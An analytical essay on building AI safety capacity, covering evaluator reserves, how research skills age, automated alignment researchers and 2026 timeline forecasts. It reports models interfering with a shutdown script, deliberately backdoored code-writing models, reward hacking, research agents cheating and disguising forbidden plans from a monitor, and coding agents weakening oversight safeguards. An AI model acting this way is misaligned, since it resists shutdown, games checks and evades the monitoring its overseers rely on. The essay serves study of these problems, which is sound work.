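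Hiring experts also could not give the government more authority over the companies. The companies had promised "early or priority access" without settling what this meant. When officials asked for the models' weights, the companies refused. The officials dropped the request because they needed the companies' goodwill and could do most of their tests without the weights. In November 2024 the government was planning to give the institute a legal basis. According to The New York Times, the institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026, and companies did not tell it how they had trained their leading models.

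The institute has become much quicker with practice. It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced in April 2026, though it may have had access for longer. In 2023 it would have had neither the tests nor the staff to do this. Mobilisation had since given it both as standing capacity.

### What must stand ready, and what can wait

Governments and labs can recruit much of the workforce after a crisis starts, including engineers and security specialists, and rent more computing power if they have the money. AI systems may also do some of the work. But newcomers need people who can tell them what to do, so a core of experienced evaluators and researchers has to exist already. This core can be small compared with the eventual effort. The Radiation Laboratory grew to about 200 employees for every scientist it started with, although this took years and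 it recruited many other experts along the way.

Alignment research also has to start early, because adding staff may not speed it up. The same is true of winning officials' trust and drafting laws that let inspectors into a company, although a legislature can pass an emergency law in days, as several did during the pandemic.

Other kinds of capacity can be kept in reserve, most simply as a list of people who have agreed to help. An AI reserve might include academics, former lab staff and security experts, with their security clearances, conflicts of interest and leave from their employers settled in advance. Training 200 reservists for two weeks a year would take up the equivalent of about eight full-time workers, which is very little for a field of more than 1,000 people. Keeping their knowledge current would be harder. Someone who last worked with a frontier model three years ago may not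 understand the latest one, so regular training would have to include access to new models.

Contracts can also be agreed before a crisis. OSRD's letters of intent saved weeks or months, and a government could agree similar terms with evaluators now, covering pay, confidentiality, access to models and who will see the results. The lab would have to sign too, or its lawyers could still refuse the evaluators access. The European Union already has a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. Its Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a law that took effect in 2025, pays private companies to be available after a major incident. If no incident happens, governments can use the time they have paid for on training and security tests.

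Exercises help only if somebody acts on the results. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019, American officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic that began in China. They found that agencies did not know who was in charge and that the government lacked money and supplies, but most of these problems remained when Covid arrived months later. South Korea's rehearsal was much smaller, but officials used it to work out how they would test for an unknown virus. In an AI exercise, a lab, an evaluator and a government office might spend a weekend dealing with an escaped model, then repeat the test six months later to see whether they had fixed what went wrong.

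Somebody also has to coordinate all this. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, found that the technology clusters OSRD helped create kept their advantage until at least the 1970s. But the agency closed in 1947, and they know of no American body today that stands ready to do its job. They suggest either a special agency that the government could activate in a crisis or emergency contracts within existing agencies. For AI, a small permanent office could keep the reserve list, renew the contracts and run the exercises. The companies that promised to hire safety auditors by 31 December could have used such a list. If the office also paid the auditors from a common fund, evaluators that refuse money from labs might be able to take part.

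## Will skills learned on today's AI systems still be useful later?

Reservists for an AI emergency would struggle to keep their knowledge current without regular access to new models. People who train now for a critical period years away have a larger version of this problem, because part of their training will be wasted if the systems that matter most turn out to work differently from today's. Toby Ord included this risk in what he called nearsightedness in 2014 and returned to it in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He pointed out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer, the network design behind them. A student who began a doctorate in AI safety then had to pick a subject without knowing that either would exist.

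### Which skills depend on present systems

| Skill | Example | What would make it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques for one kind of model | Training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate concepts | A new architecture, or just a better tool |
| General experimental skill | Trying the same tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing | Very little, while people still run experiments |
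| Knowledge of how models fail | Expecting a model to exploit a badly written test | Training methods that prevent the failure |
| Judgement about which questions matter | Marius Hobbhahn's decision in 2023 to build tests for deception | A change in the main dangers |
| Knowledge of institutions | Knowing who at a lab can stop a training run | Reorganisations, elections and new companies |

People usually learn several skills at once. For example, researchers tried sparse autoencoders on random networks and found that the usual quality measures often could not show whether the tool had found anything the network had learned. That result will matter less if people stop using sparse autoencoders, but a student who worked on it also learned to test a new tool where it should find nothing, which is good practice with any tool.

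### What happened to the work from before language models

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, set out a research programme on idealised agents, which are mathematical descriptions of a reasoner pursuing a goal. The work was meant to apply to whatever kind of AI engineers eventually built. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Few people who work on language models use it. MIRI's researchers also asked how to design an agent that would let people switch it off, but did not find a satisfactory answer. That question has stayed more relevant than the mathematics. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models had interfered with a shutdown script during tests.

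The idea of deceptive alignment also came from theory. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019, when nobody had a model to test it on. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, and in 2024 he and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment could not show that models would become deceptive by themselves, but it gave people a way to measure what had been a theoretical worry.

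In 2020 MIRI said that its main newer line of research had largely failed. In 2024 it turned to policy and public communication and stopped supporting its team studying idealised agents. Nate Soares, who had helped write the 2014 programme, co-wrote a popular book calling for a halt to developing superintelligence. Small groups elsewhere continue the theoretical work.

Other early researchers studied reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, described a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this is quicker than going round it, or covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. The second failure is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI soon saw this happen in a boat-racing game, where its agent went round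 in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Language models now do something similar in programming tasks, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback carried over even more directly. In 2017 researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. Five years later OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. By contrast, researchers have mostly dropped the mathematical penalties they designed to stop agents from causing side effects. They had tested these mainly in grid worlds, simple games played on a few squares, and the penalties had no clear equivalent for a chatbot. Alexander Turner, who proposed one such penalty as a doctoral student, later helped develop ways of steering language models by changing their internal activity.

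*Concrete Problems* came from researchers who adapted well. Amodei runs Anthropic, where Olah has led interpretability research, and John Schulman is chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, the non-profit research lab that reported apparent hacking attempts by OpenAI's agents in September 2026. Paul Christiano founded the organisation whose testing team became METR. But they were unusually able people, and they are easy to trace because they succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers of that period who left when their subject went out of fashion.

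Unfashionable knowledge can also become useful again. Around 2021, a specialist in reinforcement learning might have felt that language models were making their skills less relevant. By 2026, labs were using long runs of reinforcement learning to train language models, and OpenAI was worried enough about its largest planned run to keep it on hold.

### Interpretability changes its mind about neurons

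Interpretability provides a more recent test, since the field has revised its view of its most basic unit, the neuron, which combines many numbers into one. Early researchers found neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, but in InceptionV1, an image model, they also found one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations, so a single neuron means little by itself. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers therefore learned to train sparse autoencoders and study those instead of individual neurons.

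Nick Cammarata helped establish this view. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata rejects that reading because no later neuron retrieves the car. Cammarata also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. This made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

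In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many functions that look unrelated developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though with weaker tools and an older model.

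Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

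The new view may still be wrong or incomplete. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from a single model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word) to about 286,000. A researcher could understand every one of those neurons and still struggle to follow what they do together. The 23-model comparison does not test the 90% estimate, though, and it comes from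 newcomers' first post on LessWrong.

Someone who spent 2024 learning to train sparse autoencoders has probably lost some of the value of that work, but not all of it. Most interpretability tools still don't use individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Cammarata's career is more encouraging. Experience with an image model in 2019 helped Cammarata recognise, seven years later, what the field had misread in both image and language models. The skill of tracing circuits remained useful even though the conclusion from 2019 did not last.

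Individual tools can become outdated much faster. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that by October a fellowship project had produced a better version, which also incorporated an improvement from a third lens. But the new lens can directly replace the original in existing work, so anyone who had learned the original could switch with little retraining.

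Research priorities have changed as well. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's team towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. A newcomer who had specialised in the older goal would need new research questions but could still use many of the same methods.

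### Models' visible reasoning becomes less dependable

Many safety researchers have learned to study models' chains of thought. This written reasoning has been a convenient source of evidence, because anyone who can read can begin to check it. It matters for monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

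In May 2026, UK AISI warned that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were likely to weaken. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that this was happening. By then, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

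As language models became more capable, they did more of their thinking without writing it down. This is a problem for people whose main skill is interpreting written reasoning, and it arose without a new architecture. Other parts of their experience remain useful, such as knowing how to design a test that a model might try to cheat, or how to combine several weak signs of trouble.

The same change makes interpretability more valuable. Lindsey says one reason for Anthropic's new priorities is that written reasoning is becoming less useful, so researchers may have to examine a model's internal activity directly. A field that had trained everyone to read written reasoning would now be in difficulty, whereas one that already had some interpretability specialists could move more people into that work. It is therefore worth maintaining several methods, even when one is clearly the most convenient.

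Organisations can also keep knowledge that outlasts their techniques. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing it. The institute draws on three years of testing models in partnership with companies to propose new ones. Some of its early tests are surely obsolete, but its staff know how companies respond to awkward findings and how long a proper test takes.

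### What newcomers are learning

Newcomers mostly learn what their mentors are working on. Garg's December 2026 survey, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each entry with its research themes, one of which is interpretability. Garg had spent months applying for AI safety research posts, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter.

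The fellowships' technical projects mostly involve experiments on transformers, so a new architecture would affect many of them. The projects are also less independent than they may appear, because mentors read the same papers and often use the same open models. Two leading interpretability teams changed their priorities within about a year of each other. If the mentors are wrong about something, hundreds of fellows may be learning the same wrong idea.

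Still, a project's theme is a poor guide to how long its lessons will last. Of two people working on interpretability, one may learn only to operate a particular tool while the other learns to find out when its results are misleading. Fellows also helped produce some of the results that made earlier methods look dated. Jasmine Shone studied neurons as a fellow at Anthropic, and Kola Ayonrinde led the project on the improved lens in the same fellowship programme. Because a fellowship lasts only a few months, mentors can offer the next group new subjects, although this doesn't help people who have already finished.

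Governance training has different weaknesses. GovAI's fellowship in Washington, which is not among the four Garg surveyed, gives people knowledge of AI governance, contacts with experts and a supervised research project, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Most of this would still be useful after a new kind of model appeared, but perhaps not after an election, since much of what a fellow learns about an agency depends on who runs it.

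### How different will later systems be?

Later AI systems will probably have much in common with current ones, because labs have built their software, data centres and teams around transformers, and a new design would have to be much better to justify replacing them. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects it to use much the same main technologies as today, probably with the same leading companies. Present skills are therefore more likely to transfer if timelines are short, though there would be less time to acquire them.

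Ord expects 2035 to look much less familiar. The core technologies could have changed as much as they did in the nine years before 2026, and different companies might be in the lead after a financial crash. He concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's world.

The record partly supports both expectations, but it also suggests that architecture is not a very good guide to what will transfer. Cammarata's skills carried over from image models to language models, which are built quite differently, while written reasoning became less dependable within a few generations of similar models. Even if the critical period comes soon, a particular technique may not remain useful until then.

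A rough calculation shows how the date affects what is worth learning. Suppose specific techniques lose half their value every two years and general experimental skill loses half every ten. After t years, the fraction left is 2^(−t/2) for techniques and 2^(−t/10) for general skill. Suppose also that a week spent on techniques is worth three times as much at first, because the trainee can use them immediately. The two kinds of training are then equally valuable when

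3 × 2^(−t/2) = 2^(−t/10)

which gives t = log₂(3) / 0.4, or about four years. For AI that arrives in 2028, the week on techniques is worth 1.5 units and the week on general skill 0.87. For 2035 the figures are 0.13 and 0.54. All three assumptions are guesses, and the calculation ignores the possibility that AI will do the research itself. It also treats the two kinds of training as separate, although most people learn to run good experiments by using some particular technique.

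### What a training programme should teach

If a programme's organisers expect later AI systems to resemble today's, they should get people working on the newest models as early as possible. They should teach the tools that labs and public institutes use now, choose projects whose results someone can apply within a year, and place graduates with teams that already investigate real incidents. They can spend less time on theory and on methods that nobody currently uses. They should still teach more than one way of monitoring a model, since any of them may stop working.

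If the programme expects later AI systems to differ sharply from today's, it should treat current models mainly as practice material. Trainees could repeat the 2023 work that found neurons uninterpretable, then the 2026 work that contradicted it, and try to work out which differences in models, tools or definitions explain the conflicting results. They could study reward hacking in a boat game and in a programming agent to learn how the same kind of failure appears in very different systems. They would also need some statistics, practice in choosing their own questions, and time inside a government office or company. In the final weeks, a mentor could give them an unfamiliar kind of model, or take away the tool they had relied on most, and see how quickly they find another method.

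Most programmes can't know which future they are preparing people for. A reasonable compromise is to teach through current techniques but judge trainees by how well they handle an unfamiliar model, and to invite former fellows back for a week or two each year to work with new systems. These refreshers would cost far less than training replacements and would reach people whose original projects are out of date.

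## If AI does the research, what are trained people still needed for?

Courses on new models are worthwhile only if people still have research to do. If AI systems soon do most of it, someone who takes five years to train as a researcher may have a very short career.

A commenter on Asya Bergal's March 2026 essay expected about half of new entrants to lag behind AI permanently, and concluded that people working in capacity building should already put less effort into recruiting beginners.

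The replies to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disputed both the guess and its importance. They argued that capable newcomers learn faster because they use AI themselves, and that it can fill gaps in their knowledge, so they don't need five years of research experience to be useful. The replies also mentioned work outside research, such as helping companies or countries coordinate, and the commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research may still suffer, because mentors gain little from working with them. Many people now known for their judgement began with junior tasks like those that agents are taking over.

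### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But they did very little high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

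EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed 35% of these longer tasks unaided in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, which would account for some of the improvement. The agents' success rate was 79% at watching training runs for problems but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

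Anthropic instead measured how much of its AI research and development was led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. It estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR, working from outside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

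OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers already think agents could replace some of their colleagues' work.

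### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Those figures cover AI research in general, but two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents could do alignment research. Both came partly out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so newcomers to the field helped build systems that may outpace them at research.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

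(trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and sharing their results. The researchers tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks. In a separate trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

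| Task | Human baseline | Agents' result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a weaker model (Wen and colleagues) | 0.23, after two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods | 0.97, after five more days and about $18,000 | Chose the problem, built the test, suggested starting points, disqualified cheating |
| Ten alignment failures (Chen and colleagues) | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures | Beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average | Chose the failures and benchmarks, set the rules |
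| Aligning an early Claude Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | 72% on a behavioural audit, for the version Anthropic released | 65%, in about 60 hours | Chose the audit, set limits on side effects |

The agents had an advantage over the 28 researchers because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also beat the human ideas without solving the problems. In two runs on sycophancy, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

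Human guidance mattered less in the second experiment. In the April experiment, agents did much better when researchers gave each one a different starting point. In the August one, agents that began with an experienced researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own. The experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't prove a trend, but the August result should worry anyone planning a career of proposing solutions to problems that a benchmark can score.

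The methods did not always work in other settings. The best one from April scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but the second best made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no significant improvement.

Some agents also cheated. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In August, an AI monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a reported result, although the 39 attempts include only what the monitor detected.

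Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose the April problem because a single objective score made it unusually easy to automate. Anthropic expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Agents may be weakest at evaluation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents were poor at finding reward hacking.

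### The work that remains

People are still needed to choose the problems. Agents can't improve their score on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and the most dangerous failures may be ones that weaker models never showed. A few people can choose problems for many agents, but this is hard to learn without doing research, since most of the skill comes from seeing promising projects fail. Choosing problems may not stay a human job for long. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgment about which ideas to try by cheaply testing a very large number of them.

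Checking results could employ many more people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a good answer. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are harder to spot. An agent may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. A good programmer or statistician could learn to catch many errors without a research career, but to judge whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure, a person probably needs to have run some that failed to.

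Deciding whether to trust an AI's safety work as a whole is harder still, because the pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each have a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same assumption, and mislead only if it is false, the chance is one in five. Papers by copies of the same agent are especially likely to share assumptions. Each lab or institute needs only a few people for this job, but they need research experience and detailed knowledge of how agents go wrong. OpenAI disclosed in October, for instance, that two coding agents at the company had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

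The people who decide whether to continue a training run or release a model need to understand the advice they receive, though they don't have to be researchers. Only a few people in each organisation can have the final say. At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed and repaired a faulty system, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. An engineer who can't assess the repair, or who always agrees, provides very little control.

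Many more people have to answer to the public, including legislators, regulators, company spokespeople and the staff who brief them. They can learn what they need without doing research, as officials in other technical fields do. The claim about newcomers also applies least to this work, because people want a human in the post for reasons other than skill. Voters can remove a minister who approved a dangerous system, and a court can question an executive under oath. Even if every newcomer lagged behind AI in research, a legislature would need staff who could explain a safety case to its members and take responsibility for the explanation.

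### When there is more research than anyone can check

Checking AI-generated mathematics is already a burden. OpenAI released results from an internal model on 6 October, and The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but alignment researchers have no equivalent way to confirm that a model is honest.

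Review has become a bottleneck inside the labs too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part.

Imagine a team of 100 people who need nine person-weeks to produce a result and one to review it. Without AI they finish ten results a week, with 90 people producing and ten reviewing. If AI then makes production ten times faster and everyone keeps the same job, the team produces 100 results a week but can still review only ten. It does better by moving people into review. If review takes a share r of the original work and AI makes the rest k times faster, total output rises by a factor of

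1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is about 5.3. It cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, however fast production becomes.

| Assumption | Finished results a week | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 |
| AI makes production ten times faster, nobody changes job | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but people move into review | 53 | 53 |
| The same, and AI's results take twice as long to review | 34 | 69 |
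| People review one result in ten, and AI checks the rest | 100 | 10 |

In the last row, people no longer have to review everything. Output rises tenfold, and the team again needs only ten reviewers. But 90 results a week now depend on AI checking. If one result in twenty is seriously wrong and the AI checkers miss a fifth of those, about one bad result gets through each week. If the checkers share the blind spots of the agents that did the work, they may miss most of the bad results.

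Spot checks by people would soon reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one. An error that affects one result in 1,000 would occur about five times a year. Reviewers who checked ten randomly chosen results a week would have only about a 40% chance of seeing it at all that year. Where one mistake could be catastrophic, they would need to pick out the riskiest results instead of relying on a random sample.

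The number of people the field needs depends heavily on how far it can trust AI to check AI's work. If it can't rely on AI checkers, it needs many human reviewers, so training many people remains valuable even when agents do all the experiments. If it can, a much smaller group is enough, but its members must be skilled enough to decide which results to examine and whether the AI checkers are reliable enough to trust.

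### Why a small group may matter most at the start

Experts may have their greatest influence when AI is just starting to take over the research. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents run experiments while people set the targets, judge what the results mean and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Later, agents invent their own methods and measures, and people act more like a funding body reviewing its grant holders' work.

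Early mistakes can also spread. Under the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. If the first assessment mistakenly passes unsafe agents, those agents will help produce the evidence about their successors. A measure that a few people choose in the first year may guide thousands of hours of automated work. AI developers may also automate capabilities research before safety research, because capability is easier to measure. In the interval, human safety experts would have a great deal to do and few reliable agents to help them.

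There is some sign of this at OpenAI, where researchers' effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as agents took on more of the company's research. Automation had not made safety researchers redundant, but it didn't necessarily cause the rise, which OpenAI attributed to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of the July breach.

This argument assumes that the small group has good judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiment and a new theory forced them to abandon it. A handful of alignment experts who learned from the same mentors could share a mistake, just as copies of an agent can. Several groups with different training, in different organisations, would be safer, even if one group could handle the workload.

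Training programmes can prepare people for this stage by teaching them to review AI's work as well as produce their own. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Fellows could join the second team. Newcomers who will never run experiments as well as an agent could learn how agents mislead people, and their mentors could see who is good at noticing it.

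## How much do short timelines reduce the payoff?

Fellows learning to catch an AI agent's mistakes have to finish their training before people make the decisions that depend on the agent's work. Whether they will depends on when the critical period comes, and well-informed people's estimates of that differ by decades.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Toby Ord's March essay for Forethought gives his own forecast and one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave another forecast in May in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). In June, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported April and May answers from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

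Two more forecasts followed in November, after METR reported on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Paul Christiano gave his estimate to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen.

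| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | March | AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Clark | May | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
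| LEAP experts | April–May | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |

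Some of these forecasts differ because they concern different events. A lab could automate its own research while AI was still too expensive, or not good enough at some jobs, to meet LEAP's definition. LEAP also asked when most of its panellists would agree that such AI exists, which may be later still. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by timelines, including the first system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

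For someone in training, the important dates are the start and end of the critical period, and none of these forecasts gives them directly. Clark's milestone would probably fall within that period, while LEAP's might come after most of the important decisions. Both forecasts could be right only if automated AI research took about twenty years to transform ordinary office work.

Differences in definition don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts had a similar milestone in mind, and their answers imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, times a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it arrives this century).

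Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, in December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on jobs and economic output by now, and these effects are closer to what LEAP's definition measures.

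Forecasts have also moved quickly in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's dates had barely changed since April when it published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) in August.

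METR's report then surprised them. They took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The probability of this was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz thinks their 2027 milestone is somewhat less likely than not. Ord repeated his median of 2038 in July, before METR's report.

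### The chance of being ready in time

Suppose a piece of capacity takes L years to build and the critical period starts T years from now. The chance of being ready is P(T > L), the probability that T is longer than L. If the period is equally likely to start in any year, given that it hasn't started yet, and the median date is m years away, then

P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m)

because the chance that it still hasn't started halves every m years.

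| Lead time | Median 12 years away | Median 4 years away | Median 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 84% | 71% |
| 3 years | 84% | 59% | 35% |
| 5 years | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 years | 56% | 18% | 3% |

A median of 12 years matches Ord's forecast, and a median of four years matches Kokotajlo's forecast from March. Clark's estimate of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 implies a median of about two years. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance within a year implies a median of about 1.7 years, which would give a five-year project a 13% chance of being ready in time.

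This is an illustration, since none of these forecasters thinks the yearly chance is constant. Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), so his yearly chance rises sharply. Kokotajlo's March forecast peaked in 2028 but left a 24% chance that AI would reach his milestone after January 2037, nearly 11 years after the forecast, whereas the formula gives about 15%. The formula therefore probably underestimates the payoff of the longest projects.

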